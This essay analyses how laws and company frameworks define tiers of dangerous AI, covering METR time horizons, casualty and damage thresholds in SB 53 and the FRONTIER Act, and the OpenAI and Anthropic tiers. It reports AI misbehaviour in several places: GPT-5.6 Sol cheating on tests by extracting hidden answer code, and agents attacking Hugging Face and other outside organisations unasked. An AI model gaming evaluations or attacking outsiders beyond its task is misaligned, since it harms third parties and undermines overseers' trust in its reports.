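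Cheating made results at the top of METR's scale even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A tier that began at 40 hours, a working week, would have excluded the model under the first method and included it under the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust, but still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores and the long-term trend.

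METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a wider range of tasks. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For instance, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

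Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but how long people take to complete them remains uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours might then mean anything from about 17 to 92 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's measure is better for tracking how fast models improve than for judging whether a model has passed a particular threshold.

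The kind of work makes an even larger difference. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can complete. The two measures need not conflict, because METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while research inside a company often has neither. But if a tier began when a model usually completed a day's research, whether a model reached it could depend on which tasks the tester used.

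## Risk to third parties and the size of the harm

Under the third test of 1932, delegates looked for the weapons "most threatening to civilians". AI systems can harm people in peacetime too, so drafters need a wider category, third parties, which covers anyone who neither uses the system nor agreed to the risk. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to another one, but a third party may not learn that a system exists until it has done the damage. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to protect third parties than to protect customers.

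### Civilians, software maintainers and foreign states

Whether someone is a third party depends on the particular use that causes the harm. People who catch an engineered disease are clearly third parties. Volunteers who maintain free software are a less obvious case, because some of them may use the same AI model that strangers use to attack their code. But using the model for their own work doesn't mean they have agreed to those attacks. If a widely available model can find 500 flaws in their code, they have to repair the flaws quickly, even if they have never used AI.

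A foreign government is a third party if AI agents built elsewhere break into its ministries. Its citizens are third parties too, and they cannot vote on the laws that bind the developer. The definition also covers soldiers if an enemy uses an AI system against them, although the 1932 test left soldiers out.

Without a further limit, the criterion of risk to third parties would cover nearly every AI system, since a model that writes polite letters can also write fraudulent ones. The Air Commission faced the same problem in 1932, when it found that almost any aircraft with enough range could threaten a town. Drafters can narrow the criterion by specifying the kind or size of harm it covers.

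### Two tests from the laws of war

International humanitarian law contains two tests based on the kind of harm. The first prohibits indiscriminate weapons, those that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited. A contagious pathogen fails this test because its user cannot control whom it infects next. Some computer programs also fail. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. Stuxnet, an earlier program, spread to about 100,000 computers but was designed to damage only the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

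The test has no numerical threshold, and a drafter could apply it to an AI system that creates pathogens or self-spreading programs. But it would not cover a model that helps thieves rob a particular hospital, because that attack is aimed at a single target and so is not indiscriminate. A separate rule of humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and that rule concerns the attacker's conduct.

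The second test protects soldiers by prohibiting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, a figure that separated rifle bullets from artillery shells. Governments reasoned that an ordinary bullet is enough to put a soldier out of action, so an exploding one only adds to the injury. This principle outlasted the weight limit. Air forces later adopted 20 mm explosive shells, which weigh far less than 400 grams, and governments came to accept their use against aircraft.

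In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to make the second test measurable. Its SIrUS project, named after the phrase "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", used hospital records to establish what conventional weapons normally do to people. It then proposed four criteria for identifying weapons that do worse. A weapon would meet one of them if, by design, it caused

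- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement,
- the death of more than 25% of casualties before they reached hospital, or of more than 5% of those who reached it,
- wounds of grade 3 in the Red Cross classification, which have a cavity and at least 10 cm of broken skin,
- or effects for which doctors have no proven treatment.

If a new weapon met a criterion, the ICRC intended the government to weigh the weapon's military usefulness against the injuries it would cause, and to ask whether another weapon could do the same job. Meeting a criterion would not automatically ban the weapon.

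Military lawyers objected that the law requires weighing suffering against military advantage, while the criteria covered only the injuries. For example, an anti-tank shell may kill most of a tank's crew, but an army may have no less harmful way to stop the tank. They also pointed out that hospital staff often did not know which weapon had wounded a patient, and that no patient data exist for a weapon still in development.

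Death rates also depend on many things besides the weapon. Suppose the same rifle wounds 100 soldiers in each of two armies. The first army has no ambulances, so 30 die in the field, and 2 of the 70 who reach hospital die there. The second has helicopters, so only 20 die in the field, but some of the 80 who reach hospital arrive close to death, and 6 die there. The rifle exceeds the 25% limit on field deaths in the first army, with 30%, and the 5% limit on hospital deaths in the second, with 7.5%.

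The ICRC withdrew the project in 2001. It still encourages governments to use medical evidence when they review new weapons, but without fixed limits that decide the result.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

American legislators have mostly narrowed the category by the size of the harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

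The summary *California's SB 53*, by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists these kinds of conduct as alternatives to the harm figure, but the law requires both. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon able to kill at most ten people would meet the summary's version but not the law's.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amended definition, which the alert quotes, uses California's figures, so developers don't have to prepare a separate assessment for each state. An earlier California bill, which that state's governor vetoed in 2024, had combined $500 million in damage with "mass casualties" but didn't specify a number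 of casualties.

Two federal proposals also use these figures. One is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The other is a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the proposal was still an early, private draft as of 5 November.

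| Measure | Threats covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Large developers must publish how they assess and manage the risk |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Closely follows California's list | Similar duties, under a new state office |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill | California's list, plus help with cyber weapons | As in California; licensed outside bodies also assess the largest developers |
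| Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it | Biological weapons; cyberattack; evading the developer's control | The Commerce Department may ask a federal court to halt a model |

The figure matters much more in Anthropic's draft than in SB 53. In SB 53 it determines which dangers a developer must study and write about, so a mistake leads to some extra paperwork or a gap in a report. In the draft it helps to determine whether a court can stop a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide novices through making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of a plot to use it. The risk is foreseeable and more than 50 people could easily die, but a government lawyer would struggle to prove that the risk is imminent.

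Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim considers Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it makes a model much harder to block and sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also called the draft weaker than the House bill, though CNA quotes him as finding it "pretty reasonable". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

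There is a case for a high bar. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published that month, suggested that an agency might have to go to court, to keep it from using its powers too broadly. But the framework also suggested temporary orders in urgent cases, and it listed among its risks automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The three threats reported from the October draft do not include automated research.

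### What the figures leave out

A threshold for the size of a harm excludes smaller incidents even when their total exceeds it. A $1 billion threshold would exclude a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each, though together they add up to $2 billion. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticizes Anthropic for concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting harm from current systems. Criminals have already misused Anthropic's chatbot for fraud, and their victims are third parties just as the victims of a pandemic would be.

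Some harms are also hard to count in deaths or dollars. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its main safety framework in April 2025, because it did not fit the company's new definition of severe harm, which had a much higher threshold. In May 2026 the company included harmful manipulation in a document it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The essay attributes the change to regulators, who had begun to influence which risks companies list, and finds little sign that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

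The larger difficulty for evaluators is that "more than 50 people" describes an outcome, not a capability they can test. Suppose a test shows that a model can shut down a hospital's computers. If the staff can return to paper records within an hour, perhaps nobody is hurt. If forty hospitals share software and lose it during a heatwave, more than 50 patients could die. The test result is the same in both cases because, as with the rifle wounds in the SIrUS example, the number of casualties depends partly on things outside the weapon.

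To turn the casualty figure into a test, someone has to work backwards from it to a particular attacker, baseline and task, then choose a skill to test and a score that would cause concern. The statutory phrase "materially contribute" doesn't settle these choices, because it concerns the model's part in the harm, not how well the model performs any task.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of this to the companies. A large developer would have to explain which "risk thresholds" it uses to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Outside bodies that want a licence to assess the largest developers would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a Commerce Department official would approve or reject them. Two developers could therefore use the same threshold of 50 people but test different skills, so the shared figure alone would not make their results comparable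 until officials set common minimum requirements. Officials could update the tests without Congress changing the law.

### Probability times severity

The statutory figures also say little about probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 5 chance of causing one that kills 40. The expected deaths per year are

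10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1 for the first model, and

40 / 5 = 8 for the second.

Only the first model could cause a harm large enough to fall under SB 53, although the second model's expected death toll is 80 times higher. A risk threshold of one expected death a year would forbid only the second model.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung favour risk thresholds in principle because the limit applies directly to the harm people want to avoid. Regulators could also use the same limit for a pathogen and a cyberattack, and a company that fixed the limit before testing would find it harder to rationalise a release. But if the first model's true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, its expected death toll would be 10, and the ranking would reverse. Nobody has the records needed to tell those two probabilities apart.

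Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accept risk thresholds but object to companies choosing them. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose no member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. If all 340 million Americans faced these risks, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target between three and four. Starr thought engineers could calculate such numbers, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept.

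Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over this decision and replaced measurable safety limits with vague claims about capabilities. One company, for example, aims to show that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large a catastrophe it means or how unlikely one must be. In established safety engineering, a protective system at the highest standard level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers can also define the conditions in which it must work, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose or setting. Khlaaf and West therefore want assessments of specific uses and consider general capability tests a poor substitute.

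The argument about who should decide is persuasive, particularly for third parties, who by definition have not accepted the risk in any other way. But a national legislature represents only its own citizens, so a limit that Americans had debated and approved would still impose a risk on people in other countries.

The engineering comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is reassuring for an emergency valve that a plant needs once a year. But if an AI system's safeguards fail on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, an attacker who sends 50,000 has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Tests of specific uses would not solve this problem, because attackers choose uses the developer never approved.

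The FRONTIER Act combines probability and severity differently. Under the Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The Act sets no numerical limit and allows gains for one group to offset losses for another, so a model that brought its users $5 billion in benefits and imposed $1 billion of expected harm on everyone else could pass. A limit like Starr's protects third parties more, because it caps the risk to each person however much other people gain.

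### Incidents without a malicious user

Most of these thresholds were designed for cases in which someone uses AI to attack someone else, but several incidents in 2026 involved no human attacker. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The organisations were clearly third parties, since they were not using the agents and had not agreed to take part in the tests.

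Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that a group of more capable agents with the same propensity could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. That forecast is his own judgement, made in an essay arguing for slower development. The incidents are better evidence, because they show that agents sometimes attack outsiders without being told to.

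The formula for expected harm from human attackers, N × P × h, needs one change to cover such cases. The number of attempts N no longer depends on how many criminals there are. It becomes

N = R × q,

where R is the number of tasks that agents carry out and q is the share in which they attack an outsider unasked. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year and do this once in every 100,000. That makes 10 attempts. If 20% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A more capable model might succeed 60% of the time and cause $5 million of damage each time, which raises the expected harm to $30 million with no change in propensity. If the developer then cut q to one in a million, the figure would fall to $3 million.

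A tier based only on capability would treat the models with the higher and the lower q alike. That is sensible for misuse by criminals, who supply the intention themselves. But a drafter also needs to know how often agents that work with little supervision exceed their instructions. That rate is hard to measure because it may change with the task, and agents may behave differently in groups than alone. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined a single attack, so a tester who studied them one at a time might have underestimated both their propensity and the likely damage.

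None of the incidents disclosed by early November had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts. They could still be covered by other parts of the proposed laws. The FRONTIER Act treats any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whatever the damage. Anthropic's framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's framework, because it injured nobody.

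## Tiers in company frameworks and the European code of practice

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave developers largely free to decide which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and how to test for them. Most working definitions of a dangerous model are therefore in safety frameworks that the companies write, apply and revise themselves.

### How four companies word their tiers

The table below compares four frameworks: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025; and Meta's framework of February 2025. Google DeepMind calls its tiers critical capability levels. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that a new version of OpenAI's framework was coming, but OpenAI does not appear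 to have published one.

| Tier | What the model can do | User assumed | Numbers in the wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None | Filters, access controls and protection against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Specialists who number, for example, in the hundreds; a baseline of 2023 AI models | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
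| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | None | Cost within a factor of 5; a doubling | Security research, monitoring of all AI development, public risk reports |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give meaningful help with known threats | A novice with basic relevant training | A baseline of 2021 tools | Safeguards before release |
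| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a known or new one without people | An expert, or nobody | None | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Not specified | None | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
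| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Write exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack | At most someone who states a goal | None | As for biological and chemical, Critical |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or greatly speed up progress | None | One-fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | As for biological and chemical, Critical |
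| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Help enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | People with low to medium resources | None | Stronger security; release only after an internal review |
| Meta, High | Help significantly with a listed catastrophe without making it possible | Varies by scenario | None | No release until the risk falls |
| Meta, Critical | Make a listed catastrophe possible when nothing else would | Varies by scenario | None | Development stops |

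None of these tiers contains a test score or a number of deaths. Their figures concern cost, speed and the date of the baseline, and Anthropic puts most of the figures for CB-2 in footnotes. OpenAI does use a casualty figure, but to decide which dangers get tiers. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage figure is at least a hundred times the $1 billion in the Californian and New York laws.

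The most precise figures concern automated AI research. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, a combined 9-fold gain. Because these gains compound, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year.

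OpenAI's Critical level is higher. It requires the time needed for a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, to fall to a fifth of what it was in 2024, or about four weeks. If the step took ten weeks instead of twenty, the pace would have doubled, which might be enough for Anthropic's threshold but not for OpenAI's. OpenAI's baseline also stays fixed at 2024, while Anthropic compares the current pace with the one it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models.

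### Old routes to severe harm and new ones

OpenAI separates High from Critical by the kind of danger a model poses. A model at High makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice to produce a known pathogen. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", such as a dangerous pathogen that did not exist before. OpenAI needs its full safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and at Critical it also needs them during development, when theft or misbehaviour by the model could already do great damage.

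Before it writes any levels for a capability, OpenAI checks that the risk is

- plausible, so that somebody can trace a path from the capability to the harm,
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm,
- severe, by the definition above,
- "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using tools from about 2021,
- and immediate or irremediable, so that nobody could feasibly stop the harm once it had begun.

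Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualify for tiers. Nuclear weapons do not, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the danger on its own. It has moved the subject to a list of research topics without High or Critical levels. Requiring dangers to be measurable keeps tiers testable, but it can leave a serious danger without any tier.

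OpenAI excluded persuasion because it did not meet the severity criterion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by that decision and pointed to the level that OpenAI had earlier called Critical, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could presumably cause severe harm, even if present ones cannot. OpenAI's reasoning is therefore more convincing as a judgement about current models than as a reason to have no upper tier.

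Whether a "new route" differs in kind from an old one depends on the field. The biological wording comes closest to describing a difference in kind, because a new pathogen is not simply more of an existing one. But a model also reaches Critical if it can produce an already regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help, and in that case only the automation is new.

In cybersecurity, the two levels differ mostly by degree. At the higher level, "reasonably hardened" targets become "hardened" ones, and "operationally relevant" flaws become flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. The exception is an alternative test, whether a model can devise novel strategies, but someone would have to judge how different an attack must be to count as novel. For self-improvement, the speed test uses an explicit number.

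Making an existing attack much easier can also open a new route to harm in practice. Suppose an attack on a power grid needs fifty specialists and $20 million, so only a few governments can attempt it. If a model reduces the cost to $20,000, thousands of groups can use the same technique. OpenAI's "net new" criterion would cover this case, since under it a harm is new if nobody could previously cause it at that cost. The case could fit either general definition, as a much easier existing attack or as a threat without precedent.

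OpenAI's reasons for the Critical levels suggest that a more useful way to distinguish tiers is by whether existing defences would still work. OpenAI treats a novel pathogen as worse because society has few defences ready, and novel cyberattacks as worse because defenders cannot predict them. A tester could ask this question about existing vaccines, filters or repairs. The answer may be "partly", but it would relate directly to what defenders need.

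### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. OpenAI gave no scores and did not say which half of the Critical definition Astra might meet. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

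OpenAI normally starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached a tier. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the evidence. The group can conclude that the model has reached the tier, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The criterion for each tier is stated in words, so the group uses the test scores as evidence and can reach a different conclusion from the one they point to.

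"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, not a tier. A company that acts on it makes a precautionary classification, applying some or all of the duties of a higher tier before it knows whether the model belongs there. OpenAI's framework allows for this by requiring extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. In August OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights and monitored its reasoning for risky actions.

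OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a confirmed Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was only possibly Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on it that did not yet meet its new security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

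OpenAI did so on 1 September, for the first time with any model, and began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The definition of Critical appears to have been the same on both dates, so the change must have come from more evidence or a more confident interpretation of it. In August OpenAI had planned further benchmarks, along with tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

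Even complete results would have required interpretation. Suppose a model writes working exploits for 6 of 20 hardened systems. One reviewer may count six as "many", while another may want more than half. The second reviewer may also ask whether the model would have exploited twelve with more computing time, since OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Astra also reached Critical before OpenAI had finished preparing for it. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It does not appear to have published that update before 1 September, so outsiders could not compare Astra's safeguards with a standard fixed in advance.

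### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about several models that summer, and its reasons for doing so show how the two tiers differ in practice.

Anthropic first adopted the protections it now attaches to CB-1 as a precaution. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It still usually writes that it "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities, which avoids claiming that the model would succeed in helping a novice. Anthropic says, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Once those protections exist, applying them to another model costs much less than running a large trial with novices.

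CB-2 was a closer decision. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* adds that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true because a model meets CB-2 only if a team without a specialist could use it to do the whole job. Halving the time that a team of specialists needs would help them a lot but would not by itself meet that threshold.

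Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison, finding it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Such comparisons save time but work only if the company has already examined a model that is at least as strong in the relevant field.

Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, needed a new assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, agrees that the model probably does not meet CB-2. Most of the evidence came from tests by specialists, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. But the reviewers think fewer than ten specialists may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

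The reviewers also question one of the automated tests, in which the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimate that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. If so, a low score might reflect limited resources instead of a lack of ability. The reviewers also object that Anthropic did not disclose any outside assessment of this risk, although it had asked third parties to examine other risks.

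Anthropic and OpenAI therefore handled uncertainty differently. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out the higher tier. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in the lower tier, though it described that judgement as much less clear. Both companies still restricted what ordinary users could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes a single model released in two forms, with Fable 5.1 blocked from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable and Mythos share a tier because they have the same underlying model, but their safeguards differ according to who receives each form.

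### What the European code requires

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The code names four dangers for which every signatory must have "systemic risk tiers": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For other dangers, a company may use a different rule if tiers are unsuitable. Each set of tiers must meet three conditions:

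- the company defines the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add propensities or estimates of risk,
- the tiers are measurable,
- and at least one tier is higher than the model has reached.

A tier defined only by training compute would fail the first condition. "The model poses a severe biological risk" would fail the second. "Novices with the model grow a harmless virus as often as trained technicians" would meet both without using a number. The freedom to add propensities to a tier's definition matters most for loss of control.

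Under the third condition, a company whose model reaches the highest tier must define another. This conflicts with Anthropic's view that detailed plans for much more capable models are "overly rigid", though Anthropic could satisfy the code with a single further tier.

The code has also led companies to keep two sets of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a public framework for Californian and European rules but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists tiers for all four dangers in the European code. The Preparedness Framework has no levels for two of these, manipulation and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, not as any law defines it.

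### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They recorded quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement alongside each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

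The frameworks did poorly on numerical limits. No company scored as high as 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. The median score was 17% for the wider category of risk analysis, which includes turning that tolerance into thresholds for capabilities and safeguards. Combining the companies' best practices would give a score of only 39% in this category, the lowest of the four. The equivalent score for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, would be 75%.

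These percentages measure documents against a particular ideal. Stelling and colleagues drew their criteria mainly from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They recorded whether a company had made a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A low score for risk tolerance is also partly due to the missing data on probabilities that led Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung to prefer capability thresholds for decisions. The scores show how little an outsider can predict from a framework, not which company's models are safest. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

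California's SB 53 may discourage companies from making their frameworks more precise, unless regulators set a minimum standard. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to pause when its model doubles novices' success than a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

### Moving the line as models approach it

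Companies can revise the tiers they write, and critics suspect that they do so when a model is close to reaching one. Anthropic's 2026 changes are a good test of that suspicion because the company publishes old versions of its framework and a log of revisions.

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, leaving only a much higher one for a model that could compress two years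 of AI progress into one.

Version 3.0 also dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant revision so far. They point out that many readers had taken the old promise as binding, although it had an escape clause for cases in which competitors went ahead without similar protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched, though it may choose to pause in other situations.

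The next change was to CB-2, which had referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. On 26 May Anthropic revised the threshold so that a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists to reach it, and called this a clarification. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help but was still below CB-2. That help sounds close to what the old wording described, so the revision may have affected the result.

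Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research in April and July. Under the July version, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing do not cross the threshold. Suppose, for example, that AI capability has been growing by a factor of 9 each year, but a chip shortage would now reduce this to 3. If AI tools double the pace, two years of growth at the reduced rate fit into one, and capability still grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. The threshold is not crossed, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that is speeding up. This is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but it means that a company could depend heavily on automated research without reaching the tier.

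The companies say in their defence that early tiers were drafts. OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase. Some revisions support this defence. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it now believed that the level it first chose was not dangerous enough to need them. It also removed a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, because such details soon became outdated.

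Another argument for lighter consequences is Anthropic's view, reported by Williams and Freund, that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a line, because doing so could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, whose if-then commitments would delay a model that lacked the promised safeguards, led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. They credit Anthropic with keeping its existing protections and publishing regular risk reports, but note that it still mostly evaluates its own work.

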